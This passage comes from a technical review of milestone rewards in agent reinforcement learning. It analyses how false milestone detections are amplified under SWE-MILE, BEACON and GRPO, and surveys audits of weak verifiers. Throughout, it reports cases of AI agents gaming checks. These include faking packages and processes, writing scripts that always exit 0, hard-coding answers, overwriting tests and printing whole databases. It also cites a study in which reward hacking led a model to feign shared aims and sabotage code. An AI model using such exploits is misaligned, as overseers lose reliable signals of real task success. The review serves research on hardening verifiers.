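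The same arithmetic is more troubling when the gain comes first. Suppose an agent adds hard-coded answers that make 12 tests pass, three per edit, and later removes them all in one step. It again gains 12 and loses 6. Each of the four edits that add the fake answers gets positive process credit, between 0.19 and 0.37 if the removal follows immediately, while the removal gets −0.6 (own calculation). The process credit therefore encourages the agent to cheat and discourages it from undoing the cheating.

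Clipping also affects honest work. One edit that makes 12 tests pass earns a reward of 3, while four edits that each make three tests pass earn 12 in total. An agent can earn more by splitting its work into smaller edits, even when every test result is correct.

### Credit for single actions

When the trainer credits individual actions, the agent may keep a false reward even if a later step subtracts the same amount. Suppose an action falsely raises the potential by δ, and the potential falls by δ ten steps later. In an ordinary return with γ = 1, the later drop cancels the gain.

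SWE-MILE's backward credit counts only a small part of the later loss. The false action receives

δ − 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ × δ ≈ 0.93δ.

By my calculation, an agent that takes the false action keeps about 93% of the false reward. Even if the loss comes in the next step, it keeps 82%. Cui and colleagues report no trained agent that exploited this.

The action that undoes a false milestone receives most of the penalty. For example, an agent might hard-code answers to half the target tests, then ten steps later replace them with a general solution that still has a small bug, so the tests fail again. The hard-coding step keeps a process credit of 0.093, while the step towards a real repair receives −0.1 plus a fraction of whatever the agent gains afterwards.

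For the same reason, setting the final potential to zero would not by itself fix SWE-MILE. The subtraction would apply to the last action, usually the submission, and would change the credit for earlier actions very little. In an otherwise perfect rollout, the submission would lose 0.25 for progress the agent had really made. A zero final potential corrects the total reward, so it works only if the trainer uses that total or counts all later rewards when it credits an action.

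Backward credit also makes the total credit depend on when the reward arrives. A reward of δ at the first step adds δ to the sum of all credits, because there are no earlier actions to credit. The same reward at step 30 adds about 2.7δ, because the 29 earlier actions also receive some credit. Training strengthens those actions even if they had nothing to do with the false milestone.

### BEACON pays whole segments

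BEACON, the system that Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning*, spreads credit over earlier actions much more generously. It divides each rollout into segments that end at milestones. Every action in a completed segment receives

R_ms · 0.95^(steps remaining until the milestone),

where R_ms is the reward for a milestone. Actions after the last milestone receive nothing. SWE-MILE takes credit away when progress is lost, but this formula contains no such subtraction.

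The detectors differ by environment, and none uses a learned model. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, the detector matches patterns in the text the environment returns, such as a message that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it detects moves from one type of page to the next. ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments, reports completed subgoals itself, and Wang and colleagues use this signal directly.

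These sources probably differ in reliability. A simulator's message that an object is now hot reflects the simulator's own record. A page transition is weaker evidence of progress because an agent can open the wrong product's page. If the detector accepts the page without checking the product, BEACON rewards every action in the search that led there. The detector must also recognise when an agent picks up the same object twice, because the reward formula does not stop the agent from collecting the milestone again.

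Under BEACON, a false detection after ten actions gives the last action R_ms and the first 0.63R_ms. The rewards for all ten add up to about 8R_ms (own calculation). Under SWE-MILE, a false reward δ at step 10 produces a total credit of about 2.1δ, and the first action receives less than 0.08δ. BEACON therefore reinforces the actions leading to a false milestone much more evenly, including those that were useless or harmful.

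For each milestone, the trainer averages the reward per step in the segment ending there across the rollouts that reached it, then subtracts this average from each action's reward. Suppose seven agents reach a milestone honestly in ten actions each, and another triggers the detector falsely with a single action. The average is then 0.83R_ms. The false action has a segment advantage of +0.17R_ms, while the honest actions' advantages average slightly below zero and are positive only for the last four actions in each segment (own calculation). This comparison favours whichever agent triggers the detector in the fewest actions, which encourages efficiency when the progress is real but also encourages shortcuts that trigger it falsely.

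A false detection can also distort later comparisons, because BEACON numbers milestones in the order it detects them. If an agent's first detection is false, the trainer compares that agent's first real milestone with the other agents' second milestones.

BEACON adds the segment advantage to a second advantage based on the final outcome. When Wang and colleagues removed this outcome advantage, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%, below the 72.8% that ordinary GRPO reached. They explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that complete subgoals but lead to task failure. On WebShop, where milestones match success more closely, the drop was smaller, from 75.6% to 67.9%. However, if every rollout in a group fails, the outcome advantage is zero and cannot counteract a false milestone.

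Wang and colleagues also tested imperfect milestones in two experiments. Success on ALFWorld was still 82.8% when they removed half of the detections, and 74.2%, slightly above GRPO, when they replaced the milestones with five random positions. Random milestones are false positives of a sort, and it is reassuring that they did not make training worse than having no milestones. But the agent could not cause them, so the experiments don't show what happens when a particular command reliably triggers a false detection, which an agent could learn to exploit.

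### Dividing by the group's spread

The size of a false reward can become irrelevant when the trainer compares rollouts with GRPO. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail, and only one holds a false bonus δ. The mean reward is δ/8 and the standard deviation is √7·δ/8. The advantage of the rollout with the bonus is therefore

(δ − δ/8) / (√7·δ/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65.

The bonus size δ cancels in GRPO's advantage calculation, so a bonus of 0.001 gives the same advantage as a bonus of 0.3, as long as it is much larger than the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (own calculation for a single comparison, not an observation of a trained agent). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the general formula for groups with only two different rewards. If n⁺ rollouts have the higher reward and n⁻ the lower, each higher-reward rollout has an advantage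 of √(n⁻/n⁺). A rollout that is alone in earning a false bonus therefore gets the same advantage as one that is alone in solving the task.

By the same formula, each faking rollout's advantage shrinks as faking spreads. It falls to 1 when four of eight rollouts get the bonus, and to 0.38 when seven do. With seven faking, the remaining rollout has an advantage of −2.65, so GRPO strongly discourages the only rollout that did not fake.

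A real success in the group changes the advantage of a rollout that fakes all three checks. The table shows this advantage for the data report when honest failures end with no credit (own calculation).

| Other seven rollouts | Credit per check | Faker's advantage with GRPO | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0.1 | 2.65 | 0.26 |
| All fail | 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.03 |
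| One succeeds, six fail | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| One succeeds, six fail | 0.01 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

Small bonuses help when at least one rollout in a group succeeds, because a rollout that reaches only a false milestone can then score below the group's average. They don't help when every rollout fails, which is usual early in training on hard tasks. Hu and colleagues use GRPO and want a training signal from such groups. Their weight of 0.25 cancels there, so only an accurate progress score can protect against false milestones.

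SWE-MILE avoids this problem. It discards issue-resolution groups with no success, does not divide the outcome advantage by the standard deviation, and adds the milestone credit afterwards. It compares each rollout with the average of the others, which, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the group's mean without dividing. Dividing by the standard deviation, unlike subtracting the mean, changes the training objective.

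There is experimental evidence that dividing by the standard deviation can do harm. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. Each step's reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy, so it could add at most 0.1 over a rollout, while completing the task earned 10. With ordinary GRPO, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to predict almost perfectly but ended at 1.0% success on ALFWorld, against 49.5% without the prediction reward. Reducing the multiplier to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. When the trainer subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, the same model reached 51.6%.

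The advantages in those failed groups reached between 7 and 9, well above √7, because the software compared individual steps rather than whole rollouts. A group of four rollouts with 50 steps each contains 200 values, and a single bonus among 200 otherwise equal rewards would have an advantage of about 14. Comparing steps therefore gives a rare false milestone a much larger advantage than comparing rollouts would.

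The prediction reward was not a milestone check, and many of the versions had only one training run, with a quarter of the usual training budget. In a comparison that is still relevant to false milestones, Wang replaced the prediction score with random numbers that varied just as much from step to step but that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but training did not collapse. Random errors slowed the model's learning but did not lead it away from the task altogether, as the reward it could control had.

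Training can succeed despite the amplification. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward depends on how many of up to 40 people named an item. If only one list in a group contains a hit, an item that one person named can receive the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One model became unstable after about 850 training steps, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its output. They regard the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

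Some designs scale milestone rewards separately from the outcome. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, and scores each action by multiplying two ratings: how well the agent carried it out, and how much the group of actions around it contributed to the task. The trainer standardises these scores over all steps in the group of rollouts, multiplies the result by a coefficient α, and adds it to the outcome advantage. Because of the standardisation, shrinking all the ratings by a constant factor doesn't reduce the influence of a false one, even in groups with successes. Only lowering α does, and that weakens the correct ratings by the same proportion.

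## Which surface checks go wrong, and how often?

The reward design determines how much reward a false milestone gives, but the agent can get that reward only if the check can pass without the work being done. This problem predates language-model agents. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which was meant to show that the arm had lifted the brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raises the underside without lifting the brick.

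Most of the evidence on language-model agents concerns *verifiers*, the programs or models that check whether an agent has completed a whole task. Verifiers use the same kinds of tests as milestone checks. Researchers have audited them mainly in benchmarks and less often in training environments.

### Checks that something exists

An existence check reads a directory listing, a list of installed packages or a list of running processes. It doesn't test what a file contains, whether a program works, or how either got there.

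*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from TMax, a collection of about 14,400 synthetic environments for training agents at the command line. The agent had to repair a C++ program that finds the fastest path between two data centres, and the instructions forbade a separate Python solution. The verifier checked separately that an executable with the right name existed and that the answer file was correct, but it never ran the executable. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent computed the answer in Python and received the full reward.

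Installed packages and running processes are just as easy to imitate. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents built empty packages with the names of the required drivers. Others started a dummy process with the display server's name, or replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected ones.

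*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) lists the main check for each of 28 tasks in which agents operate Windows software, much of it old. Two of these checks explicitly test whether a file exists. "Install Chrome" requires the program's executable, and "Create PDF" requires an exported PDF, so a blank PDF would pass. For most other tasks that change something, the main check reads content, such as the text of a saved file or the changed rows of a patient database.

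LegacyWorld also compares snapshots of the relevant files and records taken before and after each run. This distinguishes files the agent created from those that already existed, and it catches changes nobody asked for. In one run, an agent reported that it had added a new patient, and the database did contain a new row, but one insurance number was 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A check for a new row would have passed this run, but the comparison with the expected row rejected it. Comparing snapshots alone would not have been enough, because a wrong entry also changes the database.

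The same experiment shows how unreliable an agent's own report would be as a milestone check. With instructions written by experts, the model Kimi K2.5 reported success in 20 of 28 runs, but 8 of those 20 runs left a wrong state or returned a wrong value. For Claude Opus 4.6, 3 of 25 reported successes were wrong (own calculation from the published percentages). Each agent attempted each task only once, so these rates are rough.

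### Keywords and substrings

A keyword check tests whether a string or pattern appears in a log, an answer or source code, regardless of what the surrounding text means or whether the program ever executed the matching line.

The closest documented parallel to the word "completed" in the data report's log is in CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One kind of attack uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause and infers information from the delay. CVE-Bench checked for this attack by looking for a SLEEP clause in the database log. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the clause can appear in the log even if the database didn't execute it. An agent could therefore pass by adding SLEEP anywhere in a query. This flaw overstated agents' performance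 by 32.5 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its items on substring matching cover whether the check handles negation ("not completed" contains "completed") and whether an agent can pass by listing every possible answer or by guessing. They then applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, the checks for 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks search the agent's reply for a passage from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them all.

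Checks that search source code for patterns fail in a similar way. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the verifiers of the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. One task requires a statistical analysis of survival times, and its verifier searches the agent's script for five patterns without running it. A single line of code that never executes satisfies all five. The verifier accepted a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers.

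Keyword checks also produce false negatives. Yao and colleagues found a TMax task in which the agent's program gave exactly the right output but failed because the verifier required the text "is_alphabetic" in the source. The agent had used the function "is_ascii_alphabetic", which fitted the instructions at least as well.

### Exit codes

An exit-code check tests only the number a program returns when it ends, so a program can pass without doing the work. In another TMax task, the agent had to rewrite a tool that checks whether a software version meets a given condition and exits with code 0 if it does. The verifier compared the new tool with the original, but the original was broken and returned 0 even for plainly false conditions. The agent noticed this after a few trials and wrote a replacement that always exits with code 0, which earned the full reward.

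An exit code of 0 meant "the version matches" in this task, but in the data report it means "no error occurred". In both cases, a one-line script that returns 0 passes the check, and some models have learned in training to pass tests in a similar way, by exiting the test program early. The audits do not give a separate error rate for exit-code checks, so it is unknown how often they go wrong.

### Page addresses and interface elements

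For web agents, a check may read the address of the current page, the position of a button in the page's code, or the identifier of an object such as a team or a file. It doesn't test whether that address or identifier still refers to what the task is about.

The best-measured failures of surface checks are false negatives. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, no longer worked because the websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. The broken checks lowered the measured success rate of one leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points.

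False positives can have the same cause. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write verifiers for tasks in web services such as an issue tracker, then reused each verifier after the data had changed. One verifier had to confirm that certain issues belonged to the Backend team, but it checked for an earlier team with that name. An agent correctly assigned the issues to the current team, and the verifier rejected the result. The agent learned only that the verifier had rejected its work. It then moved two issues to the old team, and the verifier accepted them.

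This agent had finished the task and was not looking for a shortcut, but a wrong check led it from a correct state to an incorrect one. A milestone check that stores an old page address could do the same to an agent in training.

### Test suites and final states

The most direct checks in common use often have incomplete coverage. A test suite tests a program's behaviour only on a fixed set of inputs. Verifiers for tasks such as booking a flight often compare the final database with the correct one, and they miss anything the comparison doesn't cover.

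One verifier in Agents' Last Exam resembles the check for the sales report. The task is to clean and load transaction data, and the verifier compares five totals with the correct ones. It doesn't check which customer each transaction is assigned to, so it gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer".

Zhang and colleagues measured such gaps by constructing attempts they knew were wrong and running the official verifiers on them. They made most of these by damaging a correct solution, for example by removing one step or one connected block of changes (a *hunk*) from a software patch.

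| Benchmark | Wrong attempt | Tasks whose verifier accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench | Doing nothing | 23 of 146 |
| τ²-bench | One step missing or one value slightly off | 33 of 146 |
| DeepSWE (software) | Correct patch without one hunk | 36 of 106 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Reference script cut short or output damaged | 6 of 33 |
| TB-Science | Reference script cut short or output damaged | 3 of 39 |

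The rows are not directly comparable because the damage differs between benchmarks. The rates for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science come from generic damage, such as deleting a field or multiplying a number by 1.1, which is a weaker test of a verifier than an attack aimed at its weak points. The DeepSWE count may include harmless omissions. When Zhang and colleagues removed single lines instead of hunks, the result passed in 50 tasks, but in at least 18 of them the missing line was only a comment or documentation.

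The second row is the most informative for milestones because it covers attempts that skip one required step. On those 33 tasks, the verifier caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped one step on such a task would pass about half the time.

Some software benchmarks still have gaps in their tests after extensive human review. Zhang and colleagues note that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified and discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 tasks selected from the remainder had tests that accepted wrong patches. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varies the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench therefore overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

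Tests are also unreliable if the agent can change them. In SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, the tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite the files in it without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks by replacing each test with a statement that is always true.

### Agents that do nothing

Comparing final states is a weak check when the correct result is no change. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse, but the verifier only requires an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. The 23 tasks in the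 first row of the table show that τ²-bench also has this problem.

A milestone check that "the database is still correct" would pass in the starting state. An agent would then keep the credit by doing nothing and lose it by making a wrong change while trying to help the customer. If no run in a group succeeds, training would favour doing nothing over trying and failing.

### Models as judges

A language model can judge an agent's answer, its transcript, a screenshot or the state of the system, and what it misses depends on which of these it receives. A judge that reads only the transcript cannot verify the agent's claims. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

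WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, includes some questions that have no answer, to which the agent should reply "N/A". According to Zhu and colleagues, the model that grades these replies also accepts an empty one, so an agent can pass these tasks without visiting a page.

A model judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. MCP-Atlas uses one model to check answers against a list of facts in all 500 of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues submitted the same input twice, at a setting meant to remove randomness, and the verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge also rejected 47 correct paraphrases. Its instructions allow numerical errors of up to 5%, but on 40 tasks it passed answers that were 6% off. If such a judge supplies a potential, the trainer has good reason to store the judge's first score, as Devlin and Kudenko's form of shaping requires.

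Ning and colleagues compared a model judge with verifier programs written by the same model, DeepSeek Flash. They took successful results from web tasks and changed each to violate a known requirement, for example by leaving a file out of a collection. They call these *typed faults*. The comparison covered 99 failed states and 36 successful ones from 36 tasks. The judge could query the web service for up to twelve turns, so it did not depend on screenshots or the agent's account.

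| | Failed states accepted | Successful states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generated verifier programs | 3.5% | 77.8% |
| Model judge | 31.7% | 98.6% |

The programs were much harder to fool but rejected more than a fifth of the correct results. Most of the false rejections that Ning and colleagues examined came from differences in how a result was written, such as a different form of an identifier.

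On results from agents' ordinary attempts, the judge instead did better than the programs, with a balanced accuracy of 99.0% against 92.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so the judge can have accepted at most 2% of the ordinary failures (own calculation). It accepted 31.7% of the typed faults. The two sets cover different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But a developer who had tested this judge only on ordinary attempts would have thought it nearly perfect. Training changes which failures occur, because it reinforces the ones that the check accepts.

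Other results confirm that generated verifiers tend to be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) finds that, in all 36 of its configurations, these verifiers accept valid solutions less reliably than they reject invalid ones. Official verifiers tend to be too lenient. Of 158 suspected defects in Agents' Last Exam that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made the verifier too lenient and 29 made it too strict. When a check is used as a milestone reward, excessive strictness mostly denies the agent credit it deserves, whereas leniency lets it collect credit without doing the work.

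### How many tasks can agents pass without solving them?

The largest audits so far cover five collections of command-line tasks. The auditors gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) the instructions for each task, but not the verifier's code, and told them to look for ways to pass without solving it. Another model then read every passing attempt and discarded the legitimate solutions. The auditors manually checked the first 49 environments with a reported exploit and found no mistakes.

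Three papers report different totals for this work. In April, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 331 exploitable tasks among 1,860. Zhong and colleagues counted 323 of 1,968 (16%) in June, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) counted 409 of 1,860 (22%) in October. All three count the same 3,632 successful exploits. The two later papers also agree on 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, the largest collection. They differ only on the Terminal-Bench family, where Zhong and colleagues count 85 and the October paper counts 171. A range of 16% to 22% is therefore safer than any single figure.

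Bercovich and colleagues also sorted the exploits by method, and one exploit can belong to several categories. About 62% were hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic. About 29% fabricated the expected output, and 9% inserted keywords to satisfy a check of the source code. Faking the sign that a check tests for was much more common than sophisticated attacks such as replacing system programs, which appeared in 12%.

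These percentages measure what agents can do when asked to cheat, so they overstate how often agents cheat unprompted. But they probably undercount weak verifiers, because three models with a limited number of attempts will miss some exploits. In an example from KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues report that agents that could read the verifier's code used one exploit twice that agents without the code had not found in 49 attempts. An agent in training usually can't read the code either, but it may make thousands of attempts.

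Broader audits find more flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for flaws in a benchmark as a whole. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on most of them without solving any tasks.

### Training environments

The main figures for environments built for training come from Yao and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.4 to read the instructions, verifier and set-up files in three collections and assign each environment to one of eight categories. The most common label in all three was "verifier too weak", meaning that an agent could pass without solving the task. GPT-5.4 gave this label to 40.4% of environments in TMax, 51.4% in TermiGen and 67.2% in TerminalTraj.

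These rates are two to four times as high as those for the command-line benchmarks, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. GPT-5.4 only read the files, while the benchmark audits required a working exploit. Yao and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 independently label 120 of the TMax environments, 15 from each category. The two models chose the same category for only 22.5% of them, compared with the 12.5% expected from random labels. Some disagreement over the main fault is expected because one environment can have several, but the exact share of weak verifiers is still very uncertain.

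The models' labels agreed much better on whether an environment had any defect. Claude agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 environments that GPT-5.4 had labeled defective, but on only 6 of the 15 it had labeled clean. GPT-5.4's labels put the share of clean environments in TMax at 35.8%, but the true share may well be lower.

Checks should fail in the same ways in training as they do in benchmarks. A test for a file's existence doesn't check the contents, whether the result determines a benchmark score or a training reward of 0.1. The benchmark rates carry over less well, because they measure the share of tasks with at least one exploit, not the chance that a check is wrong in a given rollout. That chance may be close to zero when training starts and rise quickly once the agent finds the exploit.

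### Are milestone checks weaker than final ones?

All these audits examine checks on whole tasks, and none compares them with checks on intermediate milestones. There are still reasons to expect milestone checks to be weaker.

A task has one final check but may have many milestones, and an agent can collect a false milestone if even one milestone check can be fooled. Suppose that milestone checks can be fooled as often as the final verifiers in the terminal audits (16%), and that their weaknesses are independent. The chance that at least one check in a task can be fooled is then 41% with three milestones and 58% with five (own calculation). Weaknesses in the same task are probably correlated, because the same developer or model wrote the checks, and this would lower these figures.

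Developers probably also spend less time on each milestone check than on a final verifier. Bercovich and colleagues observe that suppliers in a growing market are under pressure to deliver tasks quickly, often without searching thoroughly for exploits. They are writing about final verifiers, which determine published scores, so outsiders have reason to examine them. Milestone checks usually stay inside a training system, where few people besides their developers read them.

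Intermediate states are also harder to specify than final ones. The correct sales report contains one set of figures, but an agent can clean the records in memory, in a new file or in a database. A check that accepts all three has to test for something they share, which is often a surface sign such as a line in the log.

Milestones can also be easier to check than whole tasks. "The project compiles" is a narrower claim than "the project works", and running the compiler is an almost exact test of it. Some designers avoid separate checks. SWE-MILE's verification potential, for example, reuses the final tests, so it adds no new weaknesses. Its navigation potential can't reuse them, because the final tests don't depend on which files the agent opened.

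## Do agents in training learn to collect false milestones?

Models in training only sometimes learn to trigger false positives, even when false positives earn as much reward as correct results. The check's error rate explains little about when this happens. A more important factor is whether the model can reliably cause the error by doing something it already does occasionally. Nearly all of the evidence concerns checks on finished tasks, and only one of the training experiments below rewards individual sub-tasks.

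### Robots and game agents rewarded by a model

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task with a nut. The only reward came from a vision-language model that assessed, from a video of the attempt, whether the arm had succeeded. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. Such models often report success too early, for example when the arm has only picked up the object. In those cases the arm has reached a real milestone, but the model rewards it as if the whole task were complete.

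An older experiment comes closer to milestone rewards. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) divided difficult games, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, into sub-tasks, each described by a sentence. A vision-language model converted the agent's recent behaviour and the current sentence into vectors, and the agent received a larger extra reward the more similar the vectors were. Agents trained this way often did worse than agents rewarded for seeing something new.

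Similarity is a surface sign, since instructions as similar as "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" can have different results. When Huang and colleagues reversed the order of the agent's actions or added "do not" to the instruction, the similarity scores stayed high. An agent given an instruction such as "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" could collect reward for the first half alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents settled on the easiest actions that earned any reward, such as moving in a particular direction.

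Huang and colleagues also compared two artificial reward models, one that made only false positives and one that made only false negatives. The false positives reduced the final score more. The researchers' explanation is that an agent credited with a sub-task it has not done seems closer to the goal than it is, because it must still go back and do the sub-task. This overestimate of progress breaks a condition under which earlier theory limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. But the argument only loosens that limit, so it does not prove that the agent must do worse.

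The result seems to conflict with the theory of potential-based shaping, in which false negatives can be harder to correct than false positives. This is probably because the agent in these games keeps the similarity reward. A false positive therefore continues to add reward after the agent has learned what the state is worth, instead of only giving it a wrong first guess.

### Weak tests that did little harm

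*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) directly compared weak and strong tests in coding. Zhang registered the design and main predictions before seeing the results. The training tasks were 250 short Python problems from MBPP, a collection with about three tests per problem. An extension adds roughly a hundred more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Everything else was the same.

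In the runs with weak tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. This share hardly changed during training, going from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Reward was also 8.37 percentage points higher with the weak tests. But on 292 new problems, the models trained with them scored only 0.20 percentage points lower than the others, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than about 0.75 points at the usual level of confidence.

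Zhang examined all 2,821 supposed false positives and confirmed a real error in 48%. Some of the rest were correct and had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test or an invalid input. The weak tests still regularly rewarded broken code, but the model did not learn to write more of it.

One reason is that GRPO compares rollouts by reward, and a correct program earns the same reward as a broken one that passes. When a group contains both, training does not favour either one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that should have failed. Even these groups produced no detectable growth in false positives. The errors also varied, and all 55 confirmed wrong programs for the problem behaviour that recurred most were different. The untrained model already gave most of the same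 wrong outputs, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

Zhang found the same pattern in two other models of similar size, and there was no growth either when training continued to 800 steps. These models are small, though, and wrote each short program in one go. An agent at a command line can run commands, read the results and work out what a check tests, as the agent in TMax did when it noticed that the original tool always returned 0.

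### A shortcut that works on every task

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a check that had a different kind of weakness. Its tasks describe trains and ask for a rule that explains why some go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The weak check tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the task, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter check renames all the trains and cars and tests the same answer again, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still passes.

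They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps, one with each check. In the run trained with the weak check, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak check's score kept rising while the strict check's score levelled off, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the run trained with the strict check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. There was only one run per check, but the two runs differed only in the reward.

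Helff and colleagues also counted shortcuts in finished models, all from 2025 or earlier. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters took none, while its successor, trained longer with reinforcement learning, took 13. Models that apparently had no training with automatic checks took none, although it is only presumed which of OpenAI's models had such training.

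Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. The break-even calculation for the data report predicts this pattern, because faking becomes more attractive when honest work is less likely to succeed.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that whether a model learns a shortcut depends on how many tasks accept the same wrong answer. This may explain why the model learned this shortcut but did not exploit the weak Python tests. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. For each of 64 problems, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of errors constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

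Before training, about 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer and 16.0% when all problems had the same one. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem can make it more likely on the others, and rejecting it can make it less likely. If a wrong answer is accepted on only one problem, rejections on the other 63 make the model less likely to give it on that problem too. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer no longer made a difference.

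The increase from 12.8% to 16.0% is not reliable by itself, because the ten runs behind it ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, and five finished below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, however, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs. Li and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis about larger models.

If the hypothesis is right, the design of common milestone checks makes agents more likely to learn to collect false milestones. A developer can reuse the tests for a file, a word and an exit code in thousands of tasks, and the same trick then passes all of them. The gaps in the Python tests, by contrast, were different for each problem, so a program that exploited one usually wouldn't work on the others.

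### A clean exit that counted as a pass

The third check in the data report has a counterpart in real training environments. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes some coding environments where the grader treated a clean exit of the test program as a pass. A solution that ended the program before the tests ran still produced exit code 0 and received full reward.

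The researchers first taught a model about such tricks, then trained it in environments they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to use the tricks. It also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with tests, pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage research code. A false positive can therefore do harm beyond the task on which it occurs. Zhang notes that the broken Python programs were not recognisable as cheating, which may affect whether the habit spreads, but the experiment did not test this.

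Because the researchers taught the tricks and chose the environments, their result doesn't show how often a model would find the loophole on its own. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Six of the models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models that had seen no examples, two also learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving.

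### When errors only slow learning

A check can be wrong very often and still train a model in the right direction, provided the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a criterion from two rates. The *true-positive rate*, TPR, is the share of correct results that the check accepts. The *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the share of incorrect results that it accepts. The criterion is their difference:

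J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect check has J = 1, and a check that ignores the result has J = 0. If J is negative, the check accepts incorrect results at a higher rate than correct ones.

When an accepted result earns a reward of 1, a correct result earns TPR on average and an incorrect one earns FPR. The difference, J, is the average extra reward for being correct. The same holds for a milestone bonus, except that J is multiplied by the size of the bonus. If the log check in the data report fires for 90% of the scripts that cleaned all the records and 20% of those that did not, J is 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1, a script that cleaned all the records earns 0.07 more on average than one that did not.

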